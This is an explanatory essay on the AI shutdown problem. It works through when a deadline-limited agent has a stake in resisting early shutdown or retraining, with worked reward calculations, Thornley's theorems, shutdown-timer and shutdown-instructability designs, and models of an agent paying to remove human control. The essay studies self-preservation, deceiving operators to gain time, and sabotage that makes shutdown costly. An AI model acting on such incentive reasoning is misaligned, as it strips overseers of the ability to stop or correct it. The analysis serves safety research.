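# Why an AI agent with a deadline may still resist being changed or shut down before it

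## Agents with deadlines, and what a deadline leaves unsolved

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. The people who run one sometimes need to switch it off, retrain it or give it other work, and AI safety researchers have worried since at least 2008 that a capable agent might resist. Much of the formal work on this problem concerns agents that run indefinitely. An agent with a deadline is safer in some respects, but it may still resist being changed or shut down before the deadline arrives.

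Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to move a company's billing system to a new database, and its operators plan to replace its instructions or switch it off at hour four. Nothing after hour ten matters to the agent's goal. It still has a reason to object to the intervention, because it would lose the last six hours it has to work on its only goal.

Jobs of this size are realistic. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, succeeds about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer around 12 hours. Later models have succeeded at longer tasks. The 12-hour estimate has a wide error range (5.3 to 66 hours), and it measures human working time, which can differ a good deal from how long the model runs.

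The goal of a *time-bounded agent* depends only on what happens before its *deadline*, here hour ten. An *early change* is a shutdown, retraining or update that takes effect before the deadline. A *goal modification* is an early change that leaves the agent running but alters what it pursues.

### Why an agent would object at all

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final one. Almost any final goal makes two instrumental goals useful. The first is to keep running. Tarsney (2025) illustrates this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* with a standard example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead. The second is to keep the final goal itself. If someone rewires a paperclip-maximising machine to minimise paperclips, there will probably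 be fewer paperclips, so the machine's present goal gives it a reason to prevent the rewiring. Bostrom (2012) made both arguments in *The Superintelligent Will* and thought the second was in a sense more fundamental for software, since a program that can copy itself or switch bodies may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. Both arguments apply even if the agent has no fear of death or any other feeling.

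Researchers disagree about how well these arguments predict what real systems do. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many final goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could count against self-preservation. Knowing that staying on would serve one goal is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will do. We would also need to know its other goals and their weights. Tarsney defends the general idea but concedes that it may have limited predictive use when nobody knows the agent's final goals. The coding agent is an easier case because its goal and the operators' plan are stipulated, so we can ask what it would lose. Thorstad's point still applies in a weaker form, since a reason to resist is only one of the considerations the agent may have.

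Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and it gives an agent a reason to keep running only for as long as that goal extends. A time-bounded agent therefore no longer has this reason once its deadline passes. At hour eleven, after the deadline, the coding agent has nothing left to protect, neither its own operation nor its goal. At hour four, six hours remain, and the argument applies to all of them. The agent's *stake* is what it expects to lose between an early change and the deadline, judged by its current goal. *Resistance* is anything it does to prevent, delay or weaken the change, including openly asking for more time.

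### Where the deadline actually falls

Hour ten is the operators' deadline, but whether it is also the agent's depends on how developers trained the underlying model. The word "episode" causes confusion here because it has two meanings, which Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later.

The *incentivized episode* is the period after a given action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the action's consequences. Training repeatedly makes small corrections to the model's parameters, and each correction can reflect only what has happened by the time the training program computes it. Carlsmith points out that if training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, and it may be far shorter. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-looking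 unit people have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user, or a coding job. It usually ends with a reward.

People often pick the second to match the first, but the two may not match. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point of reward for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If the developers call each day an episode, but training pushes the agent to give the points away, then the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Krueger and colleagues ran this test on simple agents in 2020. Basic policy-gradient training, which reinforces actions in proportion to the reward that followed them, taught the agents to take the point. Q-learning, in which the agent learns an estimate of how much each action is worth, sometimes taught them to give, even when the algorithm was set to ignore reward from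 later days. In the results that Carlsmith reprints, three Q-learning agents learned to keep the point and two gave the points away almost 90% of the time.

Selecting among agents, on top of ordinary training, can also lengthen the episode. If developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep whichever does best in the last game, the selection creates some pressure to sacrifice early games for the final one, even though each game looks like a separate episode. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be weaker, in many set-ups, than the pressure from the direct corrections made in ordinary training.

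For early changes, the incentivized episode is the one that matters, because it determines how far ahead training has pushed the model to look. If developers trained the coding agent on ten-hour jobs and scored the finished work, training has pushed it to act at hour four for the result at hour ten. An interruption at hour four falls within that episode. If training also favoured models that gave up something on one job to do better on the next, the end of a job is not a deadline. From here on, "episode" means the period over which an agent's results are scored or its goal applies, whatever its developers call it.

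Even a correctly measured episode limits only the pressure of training, not the goals a model learns. A model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows might end up wanting to collect them over all time, since both goals can earn the same reward within the window. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with models like this, whose goals extend past the episode. But he also describes models that want reward only on the current episode, called *on-episode reward seekers* here. These are the trained systems closest to the time-bounded agent, and he warns that they too may fake good behaviour or even try to escape human control to get that reward, especially if the episode is long.

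### The shutdown timer

One design, the *shutdown timer*, builds the deadline into the reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward. The usual mathematical models apply the same reward rule at every moment, forever, and discount later rewards at a constant rate. Under those assumptions, the best policy for most reward rules avoids shutdown. A shutdown timer lets the reward rule change over time.

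Let the job last T minutes and pay between 0 and 1 for each of them, so that no run can earn more than T. Then add a penalty of C × T for an agent that is still running when the time is up, where C is a number greater than 1 that the designer chooses. Write p for the probability that the agent is still running at that point. Its expected total is at most

T − p × C × T.

An agent that is certain to stop in time incurs no penalty and earns at least 0. When p is greater than 1/C, the expression above is negative, so the agent would do better by making sure to stop. Therefore, if some available policy stops in time with certainty, the best policy stops in time with probability at least 1 − 1/C.

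For the coding agent, T is 600, so with C at 100 the penalty is 60,000, and the result guarantees at least a 99% chance of stopping by hour ten. A policy with a 2% chance of running over would earn at most 600 − 1,200 = −600 on average, which is worse than switching off in the first minute and earning nothing.

The design has a few advantages. Because the agent judges every moment by the same schedule of rewards, it has no reason at hour nine to abandon a plan it made at hour one. It also has no incentive to tamper with its own clock, since a slow clock would leave it running past the limit, which its current reward rule penalizes heavily. Earlier researchers tried to combine a "do the task" goal with a "shut down" goal so that pressing a switch would decide which one the agent followed, but this gave the agent a motive to influence the switch. With a timer, the goal changes at hour ten,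 which arrives regardless of what the agent does.

The guarantee applies only to optimal agents. Trained models approximate the best policy, and in unfamiliar conditions they may act as if they had no deadline, which is another case of the gold-coin problem. The guarantee also has gaps when an agent is unsure of the time or can trade with longer-lived agents.

The main caveat is that the rule penalizes an agent for stopping too late but doesn't compensate it for being stopped too early. If the operators switch off the coding agent at minute 240, it misses out on up to 360 points. Resources, influence and staying on are therefore still useful to an agent before its deadline, whether the job is ten hours of programming or ten minutes of folding laundry. The deadline is still a large improvement because it limits how much the agent can lose by being shut down. Without a time limit, the agent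 would have such a vast future at risk that even a tiny chance of shutdown could justify almost any effort to prevent it.

A related objection, which the design's defenders largely accept, is that a timer takes no input from an operator. Once the agent starts, nothing a person decides at hour four enters the reward rule. The timer limits how long the agent optimises, but it gives people no way to correct the agent in the meantime.

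### Stopping by the deadline and stopping when asked

Researchers who write about the "shutdown problem" usually mean the problem of getting an agent to stop on request. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, as Thorstad describes it, the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a *shutdown button*, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with any kind of request, and lets the agent try to cause one, because an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps should encourage its own shutdown. In either version, the coding agent with a timer can fail by not stopping when asked at hour four, even if it stops on time at hour ten.

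Thornley also proved a theorem about such cases, in which the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the one it expects after a press, it will reliably act to prevent the press. The coding agent at hour four has that preference, with or without a timer. The theorem depends most on the assumption that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to Thornley reject this assumption.

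A formal definition of safety can have the same gap. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down reliably in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and for highly capable agents they measure safety by how long the agent takes to get there. Suppose that every policy close enough to optimal reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies that meet a stricter standard of near-optimality take fewer than N + 1 steps on average, as long as they don't "play dead" by entering a state that merely resembles shutdown.

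The result is useful for eventual shutdown. But if N is the number of steps in ten hours, an agent that ignores its operators at hour four, keeps working, and stops on time satisfies the condition. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, an agent can resist for a while, and can even improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. They also let a designer count only certain shutdowns as safe, such as those within five minutes of deployment. A stricter limit like this makes the deadline earlier, but the condition still doesn't depend on whether the operators have asked the agent to stop.

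They name a stronger definition that removes the problem, *shutdown instructability*, from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could receive the request and open a new chat window. Their model has a place for each of these failures. The agent makes some decisions, the human then asks for shutdown or doesn't, the agent decides how to respond, and the system, along with any other agents it has created, either shuts down or keeps going. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

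- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, letting it continue would be worse in expectation than stopping it.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline.

Without the last condition, an agent could obey every shutdown request but make sure it never received one. For example, a coding agent could take the old billing system apart early, so that by hour four switching the agent off would do too much damage for anyone to request it.

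Carey and Everitt prove from the three conditions that the agent's expected benefit to the human is never negative. Where continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the human does at least as well overall as if the agent had always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down would have an expected benefit of zero or more.

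A footnote extends the shutdown problem to agents that act over many steps. One can pose a separate problem at each step, treating the current choice as the response to the request and everything earlier as background. A coding agent that keeps working despite a shutdown request at hour four then fails the hour-four problem, even if it stops at hour ten. An agent that honestly argues for six more hours, and stops if refused, can satisfy all three conditions, although its plea counts as resistance in the broad sense used here. If it gets the extra time by deceiving operators who ought to have stopped it, it violates vigilance.

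The definition requires vigilance, which demands constant supervision, and Carey and Everitt concede this may be impractical. A shutdown-instructable agent may also still manipulate people about other things if the agent does enough good to offset the harm. Finally, the definition covers only a yes-or-no instruction to shut down. The operators' other plan for hour four, replacing the agent's instructions, falls under the broader idea of *corrigibility*, which Nate Soares and colleagues introduced earlier, in 2015. Corrigibility includes tolerating attempts to alter an agent as well as attempts to turn it off.

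Carey and Everitt define their property by an agent's behaviour rather than its goals, partly because testers can check behaviour without access to a system's internals. A coding agent could therefore meet every condition and still have six hours of work to lose. The more the agent values that work, the stronger its incentive to disobey.

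## How much an early change costs the agent

At hour four the coding agent has two possible futures. In one it carries on until hour ten. In the other the operators go ahead with their change. The agent's stake is the difference in value between the two, judged by its current goal. Write t for the time of the change, T for the deadline and L for the stake:

L = (value of carrying on from t to T) − (value of what happens from t to T after the change)

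Points the agent has already earned appear in both futures, so they cancel, and nothing after T counts in either.

After a shutdown, the second term is often zero, but not always. If the agent wants the company to have a working database, and human engineers could finish the job by hand, shutdown still leaves something the agent values, so the stake is smaller. An on-episode reward seeker gets no reward for other people's work, so its second term stays at zero. An agent that keeps running with an altered goal may also produce something valuable by the standard of its old goal. The calculations below use zero for the second term unless otherwise noted.

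### When resistance pays

A large stake does not by itself make resistance worthwhile, since the agent may be unable to affect what happens, or able to do so only at a high price. Thornley's button model, as Thorstad sets it out, supplies the probabilities. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability g. If the agent tries to prevent the press, the probability falls to f. Let q be the difference, g − f, which is the added chance of avoiding the change. Let c be the cost of trying, in the same units as the reward, and V the value of carrying on undisturbed. The agent's expected totals are then:

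- leaving the button alone: V − g × L
- resisting: V − f × L − c

The second is larger when

q × L > c.

Suppose the coding agent expects to earn 6 more points by hour ten and thinks there is an 80% chance that the operators will stop it. Arguing for more time would cut that chance to 30%, so q is 0.5 and arguing gains the agent 3 points on average. The agent comes out ahead if it expects to lose fewer than 3 points by arguing, counting time taken from the job, effort, and the risk that the attempt backfires.

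*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a simpler condition, under which an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown whenever continuing is worth strictly more than stopping. In that proof, the off switch is one of the agent's own actions, and using it leads to a state with zero reward from then on. The agent avoids shutdown by choosing a different action, which always works and carries no penalty. This is the rule above with q = 1 and c = 0, so any positive stake is enough to make the agent resist. Thornley's theorem also leaves out the penalty for resisting, so even a slight preference for staying on leads his agent to reliably prevent the button press. If resisting does carry a penalty, an agent with a small enough stake will let the change happen.

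Nayebi also describes a version with a fixed number of rounds, in which each round after shutdown has its own value, which may not be zero. The stake is then the sum, over the remaining rounds, of each round's value with the agent working minus its value with the agent off. The designer can choose to discount later rounds.

Thorstad objects that this kind of comparison leaves out the effect of a request. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's calculation in two ways. First, it may be evidence that carrying on would go badly. Suppose that, under the coding agent's goal, corrupted customer records mean a loss of 50 points, and the agent had put the chance of corruption at 2%. Carrying on is then worth 6 − 1 = 5 points. If the operators' request leads the agent to raise that chance to 15%, carrying on is worth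 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, and the agent does better by stopping. Second, if the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, disobeying a request is bad in itself, and that belongs in c.

Both effects depend on what the agent's goal contains. If an agent scores only completed database tables and is sure that this is the right thing to score, the request gives it no information that would lower its stake. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a human can press a robot's off switch, and the robot can disable the switch. A robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. The robot has a reason to keep the switch working only if it is uncertain how good the outcome would be and treats the human's choice as information about that. The coding agent in the rest of this section has no such uncertainty, and its goal does not include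 anyone's wishes.

### Ten hours and ten points

Suppose the whole job is worth 10 points and the agent is certain to finish if nobody interferes. If it is shut down, it keeps only the points it has earned so far. How much it loses from a shutdown at hour t therefore depends on how the points are spread over the job.

If reward is spread evenly, the agent earns 1 point an hour. At hour t it has earned t points, so it stands to lose the remaining 10 − t points.

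If the reward rate rises steadily from zero to 2 points an hour at the end, the rate at hour t is 0.2 × t. By then the agent has earned t²/10 points, so its stake is 10 − t²/10. If the rate instead falls steadily from 2 points an hour to zero, the stake is (10 − t)²/10.

With an *end-only reward*, the agent receives nothing until it finishes the task or the deadline arrives. It has still received nothing at hour nine, so its stake is 10 throughout.

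Suppose resisting loses the agent 2 points (c) and raises its chance of avoiding shutdown by 0.5 (q). Resisting then raises its expected score when the stake is above c/q, which is 4 points.

| How the 10 points arrive | Stake at hour t | At hour 2 | At hour 4 | At hour 8 | When resistance pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling steadily to zero | (10 − t)²/10 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | before about hour 3.7 |
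| Evenly | 10 − t | 8 | 6 | 2 | before hour 6 |
| Rising steadily from zero | 10 − t²/10 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 3.6 | before about hour 7.7 |
| End-only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | at any hour before the deadline |

An agent has more to lose from an early shutdown when its rewards come late. At hour four, when the operators plan to step in, all four agents are doing the same job for the same total reward, but one has 3.6 points to lose and another has 10. The first would accept the shutdown, and the other three would resist.

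In most of these cases, the agent loses less if the change comes later, because it has less left to earn. An operator who can choose the moment would meet less resistance at hour eight than at hour two. Waiting doesn't help if the reward comes only at the end, because the agent still has all 10 points to lose one minute before the deadline. This matters for real systems because people often score a coding job only on the finished result, and an agent trained that way is in the bottom row.

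The end-only agent also responds differently to a change in the odds. If resistance became less effective, with q at 0.25, the break-even stake would rise to 8. The evenly rewarded agent would then resist only before hour 2, and the agent with rising rewards only before about hour 4.5, but the end-only agent would still resist at any hour. At q = 0.2, the break-even stake reaches 10 and the end-only agent has no reason to resist at any point. Making resistance less effective therefore gradually shortens the period of risk for agents rewarded throughout the job, but has no effect on the end-only agent until the break-even stake reaches the value of the whole job.

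### Effort already spent

Real agents are rarely certain to finish. With an end-only reward, the stake is the 10 points multiplied by the chance that the agent will earn them if it carries on. That chance can change a lot during a job. An agent that gives itself a 50% chance at the start has a stake of 5 points. If the work goes well and the chance reaches 95% by hour nine, the stake rises to 9.5.

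Past effort affects the agent's stake only by changing what can still happen. So its resistance differs from the *sunk-cost error*, in which people stick with a project because of what they have already put into it, though the two can look alike from the outside. Suppose another agent has also worked for nine hours, but its approach has failed and it now has a 5% chance of finishing. Its stake is 0.5 points, well below the 4 that would justify resistance, whereas an agent that made the sunk-cost error would defend the failed job as hard as the successful one. A third agent might take over a nearly complete job at hour nine, with a 95% chance of finishing. Its stake is 9.5, the same as if it had done all the work.

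Work already done can also lower the stake, because nine hours of good work may make it easy for someone else to finish. If the agent's goal is a working database, and engineers who took over its files would have a 60% chance of delivering one by hour ten, compared with the agent's 95%, then the agent loses 10 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 3.5 points if it is shut down. That is just under the break-even stake. If the shutdown also destroyed the files, the stake would be the full 9.5 points.

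An agent that resists more strongly at hour nine than at hour one is therefore not necessarily reasoning badly. It may resist more because it is now more likely to finish, or because it is attached to the work it has already done. Experiments that interrupt language models at different stages of a task can't distinguish these explanations by timing alone. A more informative experiment would hold the effort fixed and change the prospects, for instance by telling the agent at hour nine that the job can no longer succeed, which would leave a rational agent with no stake in avoiding the interruption.

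### A laundry robot's precaution

An agent may also resist before anyone has tried to stop it. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and earns 1 point for each minute of folding. It could use two of those minutes to make itself completely secure against shutdown, but would that be worth doing?

If the agent takes the precaution, it folds for eight minutes and earns 8 points for certain. If it doesn't, its expected score is 10 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a premature shutdown that would leave it with no points. The precaution is better when p is above 20%. In the decision rule, c is 2, L is 10, and q equals p because the precaution removes the whole risk.

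The 20% figure depends on the assumption that shutdown would forfeit all 10 points. A robot that keeps the points it has earned loses only the minutes that remain. Suppose shutdown could come only at minute six. The robot would keep 6 points and lose 4, so without the precaution it expects 10 − 4p. This is less than 8 only when p is above 50%. For a shutdown that could come only at minute m, the threshold is

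p > 2/(10 − m).

At minute eight the threshold reaches 100%. Even if shutdown were certain, the robot would then lose 2 points by allowing it and 2 points by preventing it, so from minute eight on it gains nothing from the precaution.

The formula gives a threshold of 20% only for a shutdown at minute zero, which the robot would have no time to prevent. The earliest shutdown it can prevent is at minute two, when the precaution is complete, and the threshold for that is 25%. A robot that keeps its points as it earns them therefore never has a threshold as low as 20%. With an end-only reward, the robot's folded shirts count only if it is still running at minute ten, so its threshold is 20% whether the shutdown would come at minute two or minute nine.

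If the robot doesn't know when a shutdown might come, it can use the average loss. For a shutdown that is equally likely at any moment from minute two to minute ten, the average loss under even pay is 4 points, so the threshold is again 50%. A less reliable precaution raises the threshold. If the precaution works only half the time and the chance of shutdown is p, the end-only robot expects 8 × (1 − p/2) points with it and 10 × (1 − p) without it, so the precaution is worthwhile only if p is above one third. The evenly paid robot facing a shutdown at minute six never gains from this precaution.

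Spare time in the schedule can matter more than any of this. If folding the basket takes only eight of the ten minutes, and the robot gains nothing by finishing early, it can spend two minutes on the precaution without losing anything, so any chance of shutdown, however small, justifies it. But if folding takes all ten minutes and a partly folded basket earns nothing, the precaution is never worthwhile because it guarantees failure.

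### The same calculation without a deadline

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes a similar comparison for an agent that could run forever. The agent earns 1 unit of reward per step and discounts each later step by a factor γ, a number below 1 that is higher for more patient agents. At every step people shut it down with probability s. At any time it can pay a one-off cost to remove their control for good, and the attempt always succeeds. The highest cost at which this is worthwhile is

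γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)).

The first term is the value of all future reward once the threat is gone, and the second is the value of carrying on under the threat. A patient agent with γ = 0.99, facing a 1% chance of shutdown per step, would give up as much as 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 steps' worth of reward to remove the threat. An agent with γ = 0.9, facing a 10% chance, would give up only about 3.74. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second levels off at 1/s, so the amount of reward the agent would give up also grows without limit.

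A deadline puts a ceiling on that price. If we replace the discounting in Saklakov's model with a deadline N steps away, the highest worthwhile cost becomes

N − 1 − (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s.

The 1 is there because the agent earns nothing on the step it spends removing the threat. With the risk again at 1% per step, an agent with 1,000 steps left would give up at most about 899 further units of reward to remove the threat, and an agent with 100 steps left would give up at most 35.6. With ten steps left the figure is −0.56, so the agent would not try to escape human control even if it lost only that one step's reward. Whatever the risk, the figure can never exceed N − 1.

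Saklakov's agent should act either at once or never, because its situation is the same at every step. A time-bounded agent with steady pay may have a reason to act early in the job but not later. Both versions exaggerate the incentive by assuming that the attempt always succeeds. With a lower chance of success, q would be smaller, and so would the amount of reward worth giving up to make the attempt. The formula with the deadline also assumes that reward arrives at every step. If reward came only at the end, the whole sum would stay at risk until the last step, although the chance of a shutdown in the time remaining would still shrink.

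### When the agent would rather stop

If the agent expects its remaining reward to be negative, L is negative too, and the agent gains when someone stops it. Thornley's theorem also covers this case and implies that such an agent will reliably press the button itself.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved two results about a relative of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. Their agent already knows how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If all rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available.

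Adding the same constant to every reward usually doesn't change what an agent should do, but it can when the agent can die. Death has an implicit reward of zero, which stays fixed when the other rewards shift. If rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst thing that can happen to the agent. Shifting them to a range of −1 to 0 keeps the order of good and bad moments the same but makes death the best thing that can happen.

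The same thing can happen to the coding agent. Suppose the designers deduct 1.5 points for every hour it runs, to encourage speed. If every version of the job lasted ten hours, each would lose 15 points and their ranking would stay the same. But a version that ends early avoids part of the deduction. If the reward is spread evenly at 1 point an hour, the agent now loses a net half point for every hour it works, so at hour four, with six hours left, its stake is −3.

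Combining the hourly charge with an end-only reward makes the stake rise over time. If the job takes the full ten hours, the stake at hour t is 10 − 1.5 × (10 − t). At the start this is −5, so the agent would be better off if someone cancelled the job. The stake reaches zero at about hour 3.3 and 8.5 by hour nine, when nearly all the charges are in the past but the reward is still to come. With q at 0.5 and c at 2, this agent has a reason to resist only after hour six, whereas the agent rewarded evenly without the charge has a reason to resist only before then.

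Researchers have seen the sign of the reward affect whether trained agents keep going or stop, and have mostly treated this as a nuisance. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a simple test of it. An agent can move between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving if every reward is +1 and end the episode if every reward is −1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards stopping does well when the rewards are negative and badly when they are positive.

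In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found such biases in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In the methods they studied, a second program scores how closely each action resembles the expert's, and the agent's reward is calculated from that score. One common formula for the reward is always positive, while ending the episode is implicitly worth zero. Agents trained with it learned to move in loops or make tiny movements near the expert's path, collecting reward without finishing the task. In a three-state example, the expert's direct route to the goal earns about 0.77, while looping once before finishing earns about 1.06. With another formula, whose rewards are mostly negative early in training, agents commonly learned to end the episode quickly to avoid further penalties.

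Later experiments confirmed both biases. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes tests in which agents with positive rewards always ran to the time limit and failed to learn the task. Agents with negative rewards finished sooner, which worked well when only the task could end the episode. When there were several possible endings, they often chose one that left the task undone, and they succeeded less often than agents with more neutral rewards. In all these experiments the ending was part of the task, and nobody was trying to switch the agent off. The results are evidence that agents learn to prolong or shorten an episode according to the sign of the reward, but only indirect evidence that they would resist people.

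Unlike the agent in the two theorems, AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can learn only from histories in which it survived. Martin and colleagues prove that, for the course of action AIXI actually follows, its estimate of the chance of dying tends towards zero, however dangerous that course is. In the decision rule, g shrinks, and so does the q that any precaution could achieve. An agent like this would underrate the threat of shutdown and have less reason to guard against it. But the result describes the limit of endless experience, so it has little bearing on a single ten-hour job.

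Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent that wants to stop would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop the idea into a proposal for AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. The operators would put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the system had done useful work. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers a variant with a useful task as the fallback goal, but worries that an AI might first make major changes to the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeded.

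An agent that wants to be stopped can also be dangerous, because it may manipulate people into stopping it or misbehave until they do. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than critics have claimed, while Martin and colleagues accept that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. A deadline limits the incentive to be stopped, just as it limits the incentive to resist. The coding agent that loses half a point an hour can save at most 3 points by getting itself switched off at hour four, and only half a point at hour nine, since by then it is about to stop anyway.

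## What the agent would give up, and do, to hold out until the deadline

The decision rule gives the most an agent would give up to resist an early change. There is some reason to hope that developers could build a useful agent that never thinks resisting is worthwhile, because guarding itself takes time away from its job. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls such considerations "resource-preserving reasons" and argues that we can't rely on them. His first theorem, described earlier, assumed that an agent gives up nothing by interfering with the shutdown button. His third theorem drops that assumption and shows that a patient agent will give something up to interfere.

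### Fifty facts now or a hundred and one later

Thornley represents each possible future as a list of *utilities*, one for each time step. A utility is a number that measures how far the agent achieves its goals at that step. If someone presses the button, the list ends there. If the agent's goal is to discover facts, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that it discovers six facts at step 1 and two at step 2, then shuts down at step 3.

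An agent is *perfectly patient* if it doesn't care when its utility arrives, so that ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩ are equally good. The theorem needs much less than this. It needs at least one future, with utility i at an earlier step and j at a later one, for which two things are true:

- The agent would give up an amount e at the earlier step to gain k × e at the later one.
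- The agent would refuse to gain e at the earlier step if that meant losing l × e at the later one.

The numbers k and l are exchange rates between early and late utility. For an agent that adds up its utility over time, any rate above 1 is enough. Thornley thinks an agent without this much patience would be almost useless. A step is only the time between two actions, so an agent that cared about nothing beyond the next step would seem to us to be flailing.

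The theorem also makes four assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. It never finds them impossible to rank.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Pareto Indifference*: the agent is indifferent between two futures with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
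- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

The proof of the theorem uses two possible futures, A and B. In A, the agent keeps running past the later step. B is the same as A until that step, when someone presses the button. Completeness implies that the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent between them.

Suppose the agent prefers A to B. Because it is patient, there is a version of A that it likes even better, with e less at the earlier step and k × e more at the later one. By Transitivity, it prefers this version to B. So it would accept a loss of e early on if that kept it running later.

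Suppose instead that the agent prefers B to A. Because it is patient, it prefers A to a version of A with e more at the earlier step and l × e less at the later one. By Transitivity, it prefers B to that version too, so it would give up e at the earlier step to be shut down later. An agent indifferent between A and B would make both sacrifices.

So wherever an agent is patient in this sense, it will make sacrifices either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. The more patient it is, the lower k and l can be, and the more it will give up for a later gain of a given size.

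The agent in Thornley's example would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, a preference he regards as a low standard of usefulness. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. An extra step in which it discovers nothing makes no difference to it, so it considers ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ exactly as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. So it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up 50 facts at step 1, and spend whatever it would have used to discover them, to avoid a shutdown at step 2.

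The theorem describes what the agent would accept to avoid shutdown, but not which options it has. If every available way of avoiding shutdown requires giving up more than the agent would accept, it will leave the button alone. The theorem also compares only futures that are certain, so the agent's decision rule has to account for the chance that resistance will fail.

### Patience before hour ten

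The proof works even if the future is short. The lists can be ten entries long, and the later step can be any step before the deadline. An agent with a deadline ignores everything after the last entry, but it can still be perfectly patient, giving later entries as much weight as earlier ones.

The coding agent is like this if it earns 1 point an hour and wants the highest total. Suppose the operators will shut it down after hour four unless it spends all four hours preventing them. It then has a choice between these two futures:

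- ⟨0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1⟩, which is worth 6 points
- ⟨1, 1, 1, 1, shutdown⟩, which is worth 4 points

The agent would give up everything it could earn before the shutdown to be able to work for the six hours after it. If the shutdown were due after hour eight, the agent would have only 2 points to protect, so it would give up less than 2 of the 8 points it could earn by then. With a deadline, the agent would still give up some points to avoid being shut down, but only up to a limit.

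Thornley considers training agents to be impatient by rewarding them more for facts they discover sooner. This works differently from a deadline. If the coding agent valued each hour at 90% of the hour before, the six later hours would be worth about 3.07 points to it and the four earlier ones about 3.44, so it would refuse the trade. Thornley finds this approach promising but sees a drawback, since the patience that makes an agent willing to sacrifice something to survive also makes it useful. The approach's success depends on whether people can keep the actual loss from interfering with the button greater than any loss the agent would accept.

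The theorem does not apply if the deadline is so close that only one step remains, because the agent then has no later step to make a sacrifice for. But an agent that had only one step from the start would be the flailing agent described earlier.

### What a request changes

Thorstad replies to Thornley by distinguishing two kinds of preference. An *unconditional preference* is what the agent would choose if nobody had said anything. A *conditional preference* is what it would choose given that, for example, someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog has both, since it wants to eat something but drops it when told to.

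Thorstad thinks Thornley's first theorem describes only unconditional preferences, and therefore adds a stage to the model in which a person either requests shutdown or doesn't before the agent chooses. An agent might see nothing wrong with interfering with the shutdown button when nobody has requested shutdown, but object to doing so after a request, even if everything that follows is the same. Such an agent breaks the theorem's assumption that it doesn't care whether it has interfered. An agent that treats the request as evidence can change its choice without breaking that assumption.

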